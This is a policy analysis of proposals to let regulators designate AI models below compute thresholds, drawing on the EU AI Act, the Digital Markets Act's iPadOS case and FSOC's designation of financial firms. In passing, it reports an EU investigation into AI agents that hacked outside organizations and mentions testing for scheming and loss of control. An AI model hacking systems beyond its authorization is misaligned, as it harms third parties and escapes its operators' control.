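The two states differ more on timing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts developers' usual deadline for incident reports in California at 15 days, while CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* puts New York's at 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois joined them in 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315 shortly before the June federal draft appeared. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors treat the three states' laws as closely related.

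### Federal texts that start from capability

Before any of these laws, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined powerful models partly by their performance, or potential performance after easy modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. For reporting, however, the order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations and left the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions. In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports from companies that were training a model above 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The bureau hadn't issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

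A July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner again used similar wording. It defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety (U.S. Senate, 2026). Several models combined into one system can also qualify. The definition has no compute number, so a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could meet it, as could one trained with a hundred times as many.

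The drawback is that developers would struggle to know whether they were covered. Further training was enough to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking, so on a literal reading GLM-5.2 was already a model that "could be modified" to perform at that level. The same could be true of almost any capable open-weight model.

A definition like this is easier to follow if an agency announces which models meet it. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, comes closest to requiring that. Its main section opens with the heading "Designation of covered models". Commerce would designate the models capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety, according to the Office of Rep. Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. The deadline for the regulations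 is 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9477*, and Commerce would have to consult developers on the thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

Commerce could use this power to cover a model below 10^26. But the bill itself sets no compute threshold, so even the largest models would not be covered until Commerce wrote its regulations. The bill also requires less of developers than the FRONTIER Act does. Their main duty would be to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovery. Commerce could satisfy the bill with a regulation that defines a class of models by test scores, so it might never name an individual model.

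A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal combines the two approaches in the opposite order, selecting models by compute and then testing their capabilities. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an Energy Department program that would test for scheming, loss of control and use by foreign adversaries, sometimes in classified evaluations. The program would produce good evidence about capabilities, but only for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations.

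The White House has relied on cooperation instead. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of advanced models' cyber abilities, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). A voluntary program can include a small model without a dispute over thresholds, but it is least useful for the developers that most need watching, because they can decline to take part.

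### Congress in December 2026

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Moran's bill went to Energy and Commerce with no co-sponsors. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

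By then the debate had moved to stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Each of the three bills would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill with Trahan, has not formally backed her revision.

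None of the three overrides stronger state laws. If that does not change, the difficulties with section 9 disappear, and a state could cover models below the threshold whatever Congress decided. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" and describes it as built to adapt as the technology changes. A designation power would be one way to adapt, and a threshold that the regulator could lower would be another.

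Hashim notes that timing is a weakness of the SAFE AI Act. Most of its measures would begin only after 18 months. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations when the bill passes would take about 2.5 × 10^25 when those measures begin.

A mistaken designation would also do more harm under the new bills. The MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet federal safety standards. A small developer brought into either system because of a few test results would face much heavier demands than reporting. If Congress adds a designation power to one of these bills, designation should probably trigger only the reporting duties.

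Even in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, allowing the Under Secretary to designate models below the compute threshold would take more than one added clause. If Congress widened only the definition of "frontier model" to include designated models, the company behind such a model would still have no duties, because the definition of "frontier developer" has its own compute condition. If Congress changed both definitions, the company would have to report but would also become subject to emergency orders, with penalties of up to $10 million a day. The change would also widen the meaning of "catastrophic risk", and with it the bar on state transparency and auditing rules.

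The bill would therefore have to state which provisions apply to a designated model. It would also need a new test for designation, such as whether the model is as capable as a named model above the threshold. "Catastrophic risk" couldn't serve as the test, because the bill defines it as a risk that only a frontier model can pose.

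## The European Commission's power to designate AI models

The European Union's AI Act contains a test of the kind the FRONTIER Act would need. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can place a model trained with less compute than the threshold in the Act's strictest class of general-purpose models if it is equivalent to the models already there. The Commission had announced no such designation by early December 2026, but it had used a similar power over Apple's iPad operating system.

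### Two routes into the systemic-risk class

*Article 51* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out two ways to classify models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in point (a), after considering the criteria in Annex XIII.

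EU law presumes that a model above the compute threshold belongs in the class, but the developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's classification depends on compute alone.

On a literal reading, even the first route doesn't depend on compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations that matched the best models would have high-impact capabilities, and would belong to the class without a Commission decision. But its developer is unlikely to report it voluntarily. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines calls the first route the "compute threshold condition" and ties the duty to notify to that threshold. In practice, a model below the threshold will probably enter the class only by designation.

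The Act is unclear about how capable such a model has to be. *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, the standard rises with every new frontier model, so an open-weight model that is three to six months behind never meets it.

The same recital later describes designation as a way to reach models equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold". That group includes GPT-4, which passed 10^25 operations in 2023 by Epoch AI's estimate. Every sub-threshold model in Epoch AI's comparison now scores well above GPT-4, so on this reading the Commission could designate many models, including some that nobody would call frontier. A court would probably look for a reading between this one and the narrower one. A US statute could avoid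 the ambiguity by naming the models that count for the comparison, or by limiting how old they may be.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, mainly to simplify it and delay some of its rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change Articles 51, 52, 90 or 94 or Annex XIII, but it restated the Commission's power to revise the compute threshold and the Annex XIII criteria through delegated acts. These are EU regulations that take effect unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. The Commission may raise or lower the threshold to reflect the state of the art, while the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise it.

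### Article 52 in order

*Article 52* first requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or of learning that the model will meet it. The notice may therefore be due before training has finished.

The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative if it finds that the model poses systemic risk and the developer hasn't notified the Commission. *Recital 113*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies this to models the Commission didn't know about and to developers that failed to notify it. The power mainly stops a company above the threshold from avoiding its duties by not reporting its model.

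A developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, doesn't present systemic risks. According to the FAQ, it may argue that the model is less capable than one would expect from its compute. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the developer hears of the decision. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model met the threshold.

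No presumption applies to a model below the threshold, so the Commission has to justify designating it. Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate such a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act's enforcement.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and include a point of contact for the developer. The Commission can then investigate, after informing a board of member-state representatives. It doesn't have to act on an alert and can designate a model without one.

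The two articles are slightly inconsistent. Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete risk, not to alerts that a model meets the conditions in Article 51, which are the more obvious basis for a designation. This probably makes no practical difference, because the Commission could use the same facts to designate the model on its own initiative.

The rules on gathering evidence are a more serious weakness. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks only if the model is already in the systemic-risk class. It can evaluate any other general-purpose model only to check compliance with existing duties, and only if the developer's documents aren't enough. The Commission could argue that it was checking whether the developer should have notified it about the model, but the developer might dispute that. This is a small problem for open-weight models,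 because the Commission can download the weights and test them, as CAISI does. For a closed model, it might have to rely on the access that any customer can buy.

Designation has no expiry date. Under Article 52(5), the developer can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the decision, and only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again. A developer that thinks the original decision was wrong would have to go to court instead, because its reasons wouldn't be new. Being overtaken by newer models is a better argument for reassessment, at least if the standard is equivalence to the most advanced models.

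The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A company therefore can't expect its designation to stay confidential.

### The Annex XIII criteria, applied to Kimi K2.5

The Commission must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. The annex does not weight the criteria or set minimum values for them, apart from one presumption about business users.

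Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026, is a good test case because its estimated training compute is 58% of the European threshold. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with the technical details Moonshot published at release.

| Criterion | Kimi K2.5 | Effect on the case for designation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | About 1 trillion, with 32 billion active for each token | Some support |
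| (b) Quality or size of the data set | About 30 trillion tokens of text and images, including the training of the K2 base model | Some support |
| (c) Training compute, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy | 5.8 × 10^24 operations | Against, though not by much |
| (d) Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Takes text, images and video; produces text | Some support |
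| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 150 for GPT-5; can direct up to 100 sub-agents at once | Strong support |
| (f) High impact on the EU market due to reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | No reliable count, since anyone can download the model without registering | Unclear |
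| (g) Number of registered end users | No reliable count, for the same reason | Unclear |

Because training compute depends on parameters and data, criteria (a) to (c) partly measure the same thing. A model that owes its ability to better algorithms or distillation will tend to score poorly on all three. Kimi K2.5 scores fairly well on (a) only because it has many parameters that are inactive at any one time.

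Most of the case would therefore rest on criterion (e). In guidance on AI agents, the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. Kimi K2.5 is strong on both. Its benchmark score was also within the margin of error of GPT-5's, but GPT-5 was five months old by then and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2.

In January, Kimi K2.5 was clearly equivalent to some models above the threshold, but whether it matched the most advanced ones was arguable at best. The case for a match weakened that spring with GPT-5.5, which scored about 10 points higher. By the time the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which may be above the threshold anyway.

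### Reach as a ground for designation

Criteria (f) and (g) measure how many people and businesses use a model, which is evidence of its reach but only weak evidence of its capability. This is why Article 51(1)(b) refers to "capabilities or an impact". A model could in principle qualify because it is popular, even if several others are much more capable.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) defend this idea in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's research service. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and are mainly concerned about bias. A chatbot with a slight political slant may barely affect any one user, but it could shift public opinion if millions rely on it, even if its model is not at the frontier. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes",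 but they think the milder harms are almost certainly happening already. They propose that developers above certain thresholds report their monthly user numbers.

A designation based only on reach could be challenged in court. Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A developer could argue that a popular but mediocre model has no such capabilities, and so can't pose a systemic risk however many people use it. The Commission would point to the word "impact" in Article 51(1)(b) and to Recital 111, which treats reach as a separate ground. Both arguments are reasonable, and the EU courts haven't ruled on the question.

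The criteria are also hard to apply to open-weight models. The 10,000 figure refers to business users to whom the developer or others have "made available" the model, which is a looser test than actual use. If a large cloud company offered Kimi K2.5 to all its European business customers, the Commission might argue that the offer alone was enough to reach 10,000. Moonshot would reply that most of those customers had never used the model.

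The reach criteria are a poor fit for a US law on catastrophic misuse. A small model in a homework app might have tens of millions of users and no ability to help with a cyberattack, while a model with a few hundred expert users could be much more dangerous. User numbers might still help an agency decide which of several equally capable models to examine first.

### What a designated developer must do

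Designation in the EU brings much more than a reporting duty. According to the FAQ, the developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

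These duties add to those that apply to general-purpose models as a whole, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The change would affect open-source developers most. They normally don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, provide documentation to companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They lose all three exemptions if their model enters the systemic-risk class.

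The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Those measures can include withdrawing a model from the market.

The Commission's guidelines also address how to treat later versions of a model, which US bills mostly leave open. They count further training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the Commission had designated GLM-5.2, the designation would presumably have carried over to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built on the same base. Another company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, that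 would be about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, far more than most companies use for fine-tuning.

### The right to be heard and review in court

Article 94 gives model developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, a general law on product safety checks. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for its decision, send the decision to the company without delay and explain how the company can challenge it. Before deciding, it must give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In an emergency it can decide first, but must then let the company respond as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

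The Commission could argue that Article 94 doesn't apply to designation, since the article is in the part of the Act on supervision and enforcement and designation is in the part on classification. It would gain little by doing so, because Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already entitles anyone to see their own file and to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them.

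The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out detailed procedures that would make these rights easier to use, but it covers model evaluations and fines, not designation. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond, may submit 50 pages of argument plus annexes, and can have outside lawyers and technical experts examine the Commission's file. A company facing designation has only the general rights. Ten working days isn't long to answer a case built on benchmark results, especially if the developer wants to rerun the tests.

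A designated developer may have a lot at stake under the same regulation. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, objected in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) to a draft provision that let the Commission order urgent interim measures against model developers. The group argued that the AI Act gave the Commission no such power over models, that the draft lacked a right to be heard, and that the measures might be unworkable for open-source models. The final version still lets the Commission order such measures, including keeping a model off the market, and still contains no express right to a hearing beforehand.

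A developer has two months after being notified of a designation to ask the EU's General Court to annul it. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power, broke an essential procedural rule, misread the law or misused its authority. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The designation stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

The courts give the Commission considerable discretion on technical questions, but they do examine its evidence. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. A designation based on one public benchmark that the model may have memorized would be vulnerable under this test. It would be much harder to challenge if the Commission had run its own private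 tests. If the developer wins, the court annuls the decision but doesn't classify the model, so the Commission can try again with better evidence.

### The record up to December 2026

There is no public sign that the Commission has designated a sub-threshold model or that the scientific panel has sent it a qualified alert. The panel's members took up their posts only in June 2026 and first met in person on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes them as still working out the scope of their first projects and mentions no alert. Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish an alert, so a confidential one is possible. A designation would be harder to keep confidential because of the public list.

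The Commission has also had more urgent work. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations. The panel helped write the questions for both companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small unit with urgent work is unlikely to seek out more models to supervise.

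The low European threshold also reduces the need for designations. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 operations within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so. An internal note from February made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of late July.

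Designation would become much more important if the Commission raised the threshold to the American level of 10^26. Kimi K3 and some of the leading closed models of 2025 would almost certainly be below it, and the Commission would need Article 51(1)(b) to keep any of them in the class. A US law using the 10^26 threshold would need a similar power from the start to cover these models.

### How the Commission designated iPadOS

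The Digital Markets Act, an EU law from 2022, gives the Commission a similarly structured power. It places special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose online platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain financial thresholds and its platform has had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years running. A company above the thresholds can contest this presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", a phrase the AI Act repeats. Under Article 3(8), the Commission can also designate a company that misses some of the thresholds, after a market investigation.

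On 5 September 2023 the Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper for the iPhone's operating system, the App Store and the Safari browser. Apple's tablet system, iPadOS, didn't meet the thresholds, so the Commission opened an investigation into it that day. The Commission designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024, just under eight months later and within the law's 12-month target. Apple then had six months to comply.

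As evidence, the Commission reported in its announcement that the number of business users was 11 times the threshold, and that the number of end users was close to its threshold and likely to rise. It also found that both groups were locked in. Apple's other products and services discouraged iPad owners from switching to another tablet system, and app makers, particularly those making games, couldn't easily abandon such a large and profitable group of customers.

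iPadOS was therefore a near miss on one measure, with strong evidence on the others. Kimi K2.5 looks similar in some ways, since its compute was more than half the threshold and its test scores were high. But the Commission could count Apple's business users and observe a market position that had lasted for years. Evidence about an AI model's capabilities is less settled.

Apple appears not to have challenged the iPadOS decision in court, although it had already sued over parts of its 2023 designation. A lawsuit by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a better guide to how judges treat these cases. ByteDance was above the thresholds but claimed to be an exception. The General Court refused to suspend the designation in February 2024 and dismissed the case that July, eight months after ByteDance filed it. The court found some errors in the Commission's reasoning, but none serious enough to change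 the result.

An eight-month inquiry was reasonable for iPadOS, which was still the iPad's operating system when the inquiry ended. Eight months would have been too slow for Kimi K2.5, because an investigation opened at its release in January 2026 would have ended in September, two months after Moonshot replaced it with K3. The AI Act requires no formal investigation before a designation, so the Commission could act faster, perhaps within the few weeks that CAISI has needed to test a new model. The Commission would then have less time to gather evidence, and the developer might have little more than the minimum 10 working days to respond to it.

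## The Financial Stability Oversight Council's designations

Since 2010, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of financial regulators chaired by the US Treasury Secretary, has had the power to designate large financial firms that aren't banks for supervision by the Federal Reserve. It has designated four firms. A federal court cancelled one designation in 2016, and the council withdrew the other three by 2018. It hasn't designated another firm since.

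### Why Congress created the power

In 2008 the Fed supervised companies that owned ordinary banks, but some of the firms at the centre of the financial crisis were outside its authority. The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, on huge amounts of mortgage debt. When the debt lost value, AIG couldn't meet its obligations to banks around the world, and the government eventually committed about $182 billion to rescue it. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank also outside the Fed's supervision, went bankrupt the week the rescue began. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), some observers thought gaps and silos in financial regulation had kept regulators from responding well as the crisis built up.

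Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which combined a threshold with a designation power. Companies that own banks came under stricter standards automatically if they had at least $50 billion in assets, a figure Congress raised to $250 billion in 2018. For other financial firms, Congress set no threshold and let FSOC choose which ones to designate. Size is a poor guide to the danger these firms pose. An asset manager may handle trillions of dollars of its clients' money, while a much smaller firm that borrows heavily from week to week could fail suddenly and cause its lenders to fail too.

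FSOC has ten voting members. Nine of them head federal bodies such as the Treasury, the Fed and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the tenth is an independent insurance expert appointed by the President. State regulators attend but cannot vote.

### What section 113 requires

The power is in section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which LegalFix's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* reproduces. It applies only to firms that get at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities or have at least 85% of their assets in them. FSOC can designate such a firm on either of two grounds:

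- "Material financial distress" at the firm could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States.
- The nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the firm's activities could pose such a threat, even if the firm is healthy.

FSOC relied on the first ground for all four firms. The Act doesn't define "material financial distress" or "threat to the financial stability of the United States", and most of the later disputes were about what these phrases mean.

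Congress also listed ten factors that the council must consider. Several concern the firm's finances: its debt relative to its capital, its off-balance-sheet exposures, its assets, and its liabilities, including how much it relies on short-term funding. Others concern the people and firms that depend on it, such as large banks that trade with it, households and businesses that borrow from it, and low-income or minority communities that might lose access to credit if it failed. The council must also consider the firm's mix of activities, whether it owns its assets or manages them for others, and how closely other agencies already regulate it. The council can add "any other risk-related factors" it considers appropriate. Like the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act, the factors have no weights.

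The council can designate a firm only if two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary, vote to do so. The Secretary therefore has a veto, and the members can't delegate the decision. Before the final vote, the council must consult any agency that already regulates the firm, give the firm written notice with reasons, and hold a written or oral hearing if the firm asks for one. If the council finds the threat too urgent for these steps, the same two-thirds majority can waive them and let the firm respond afterwards.

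| Step | Ordinary procedure | Emergency procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the firm | Before the final decision | Within 24 hours of the waiver |
| Firm's request for a hearing | Within 30 days of the notice | Within 10 days of the notice |
| Hearing | Within 30 days of the request | Within 15 days of the request |
| Final decision after a hearing | Within 60 days | Within 30 days |

The ordinary steps take up to 120 days from notice to decision, and the emergency steps up to 55. Neither figure includes the council's earlier investigation, which has no statutory deadline and took much longer. FSOC has never used the emergency procedure to designate a firm.

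The council must review every designation at least once a year and rescind it if neither ground for designation still applies to the firm. Rescission also requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary. A designated firm has 30 days to sue in a federal district court. The court reviews whether the designation was arbitrary and capricious, and can either dismiss the case or order the council to rescind the designation.

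Designation brings the firm under the Fed's supervision and the standards in section 165 of the Act, which Justia's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies* sets out. These standards include rules on capital and liquidity, regular stress tests, and a plan for winding the firm up if it fails. The Fed tailors them to the firm only after the designation, so when FSOC votes, neither it nor the firm knows exactly what the firm will have to do.

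### The three-stage screen of 2012

Congress didn't explain how FSOC should choose candidates from thousands of financial firms. In April 2012 the council issued a procedural rule with an appendix of guidance describing a three-stage review.

Stage 1 was a numerical screen. A firm passed to the next stage if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other thresholds:

- $30 billion in credit default swaps on the firm's own debt, a sign that many investors would be affected if it defaulted
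- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities, meaning money it owed on contracts such as swaps
- $20 billion in outstanding debt
- assets of at least 15 times its equity, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders
- short-term debt of at least 10% of its assets.

FSOC expected fewer than 50 firms to meet these conditions. A firm could largely tell from its own accounts whether it met them, which gave it some of the advance warning that a compute threshold gives AI developers. The council could also review firms that did not meet the conditions.

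In stage 2, staff studied the remaining firms using public information and data from other regulators. The council notified firms that it was considering them, and required data from them, only if they reached stage 3. Its vote on a proposed designation then started the statutory deadlines. In February 2015, after complaints that firms learned of the process too late, the council began notifying them during stage 2 and offering more meetings with its staff.

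The guidance also sorted the statutory factors into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could take over the firm's services) were meant to measure how badly the firm's distress would hurt the economy. Leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation were meant to measure how vulnerable the firm was to distress. This distinction became important when MetLife sued.

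### The four designations

| Firm | Main business | Designated | Designation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017, by the council |
| GE Capital | Lending and leasing | July 2013 | June 2016, by the council |
| Prudential Financial | Life insurance and retirement products | September 2013 | October 2018, by the council |
| MetLife | Life insurance | December 2014 | March 2016, by a court |

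AIG and GE Capital were the easier cases for designation. AIG had needed the largest rescue of the 2008 financial crisis. GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, had relied on commercial paper, which is short-term debt that firms must keep renewing. When the commercial paper market froze in 2008, GE Capital needed government guarantees for its debt.

The designations of Prudential and MetLife were harder to justify because neither company had failed in the crisis. FSOC worried that if a big life insurer got into trouble, its creditors would suffer losses, and customers would cash in their policies and force it to sell assets quickly at low prices. Roy Woodall, the council's independent insurance expert, voted against both designations. In the Prudential case, he objected that FSOC had imagined all the company's insurance businesses failing at once and had treated insurance customers like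 bank depositors, who can withdraw their money at any time. Many life policies carry penalties for early withdrawal, and state regulators can freeze withdrawals in a crisis.

The investigations were slow. MetLife learned in July 2013 that it had reached stage 3, received a proposed designation in September 2014 and had an oral hearing that November. The council issued its final decision in December, 17 months after the stage 3 notice.

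### How three firms got out

GE Capital is the clearest example of a firm losing its designation by becoming less risky. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of GE Capital. It separated from its consumer credit card company, Synchrony, sold its US online deposit business to Goldman Sachs, and sold large portfolios of loans and property. By 2016 GE Capital had more than halved its assets and cut its commercial paper from about $43 billion to about $5 billion. It no longer owned a US bank or lent to American consumers and small businesses. At the end of March 2016 it asked FSOC to rescind the designation, and the council did so within three months.

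General Electric also had commercial reasons for the sale, since investors had long thought GE Capital made the company's profits hard to predict. But the case shows that a designated firm could plan how to get its designation removed. FSOC's written explanation identified the sources of risk, and once GE Capital had reduced them, FSOC could rescind the designation through its annual review.

AIG had also changed by 2017. It had sold its aircraft leasing and mortgage insurance businesses and wound down most of the trading that nearly destroyed it in 2008, though much of that happened before FSOC designated it in 2013. The council also reconsidered whether customers would cash in their policies in a panic, and found this less likely than it had in 2013. The vote was six to three, just enough for a two-thirds majority of those voting. The heads of the consumer finance bureau, the federal deposit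 insurer and the housing finance agency voted against.

Prudential's exit depended even more on the council's analysis. The company had more assets in 2018 than when FSOC designated it. The council pointed to changes in the business and to stronger supervision by New Jersey, its home state, but it was also less concerned about how policyholders would behave. By then, the Trump administration had replaced most of President Obama's appointees to the council. When a designation depends on a prediction, new officials can revise it if they predict something different.

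### MetLife v. FSOC

MetLife, the largest US life insurer, sued FSOC in January 2015, arguing that it had broken its own rules, relied on implausible assumptions and ignored the costs of designation. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary of the case, FSOC had relied on two "channels" through which MetLife's problems could spread: losses to firms and investors with money at stake in MetLife, and a rapid sale of its assets.

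On 30 March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rescinded MetLife's designation in a short order, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). MetLife won on two of its claims and part of a third, and lost the rest, including its argument that it wasn't a financial firm within the meaning of the Act. The court kept the full opinion under seal for another week. In it, Collyer called FSOC's process "fatally flawed", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016).

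#### The departure from the guidance

In its 2012 guidance, the council treated leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation as evidence of how vulnerable a firm was to distress. When it reviewed MetLife, it assumed the company was already in distress and used all six categories to assess the consequences. The council told the court that it had never promised to assess a firm's vulnerability.

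In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) found that the guidance plainly did contain such a promise. The Supreme Court had held in *FCC v. Fox Television* (2009) that an agency can change its policy but must acknowledge the change and give a reason. FSOC had done neither, and it had to do both even though its guidance wasn't a binding rule.

#### The losses FSOC didn't estimate

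FSOC had also said in the guidance that a firm posed a threat only if its distress could disrupt the financial system badly enough to cause "significant damage" to the broader economy. Collyer found that the council hadn't applied this test to MetLife. The council had added up what other firms had at stake, but hadn't estimated how much they would lose or shown that the losses would destabilize them.

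Suppose an insurer owes a bank $5 billion, and the bank holds $4 billion of the insurer's bonds as collateral. If the insurer defaults and the bonds keep their value, the bank loses at most $1 billion. It may lose much less, because insolvent firms usually pay some of what they owe. The $5 billion figure measures the size of the connection but is a poor guide to the damage a default would cause. Collyer thought FSOC had mostly added up exposures like this one and assumed that the damage would follow.

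#### The costs

FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, arguing that Congress hadn't listed cost among the factors in section 113. But in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), nine months before Collyer's ruling, the Supreme Court had held that the Environmental Protection Agency had to consider cost before deciding that regulating power plants was "appropriate". Section 113 requires the council to consider other risk-related factors it "deems appropriate", and Collyer read that word the same way.

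MetLife had also argued that if designation cost it billions of dollars, it might have less money to survive a crisis and become more likely to fail. Collyer concluded that FSOC couldn't rationally count the benefits of designation and leave out its costs.

*Risk is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, argued that the decision gave other designated firms a framework for challenging their status, but none of them used it. GE Capital was already negotiating its exit, and AIG and Prudential waited for the council to change its mind.

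### The criticism and the appeal

Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed with the ruling, arguing that it imposed requirements Congress had never enacted, and the government appealed. MetLife (2016), the company's brief to the appeals court, lists law professors such as Saule Omarova, Adrian Vermeule and Daniel Schwarcz among the outsiders who filed arguments in the case. The professors supported FSOC, as did the former Fed chairs Paul Volcker and Ben Bernanke. MetLife's supporters included life insurers, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Cato Institute and the association of state insurance commissioners, according to the brief by Academic Experts in Financial Regulation (2016).

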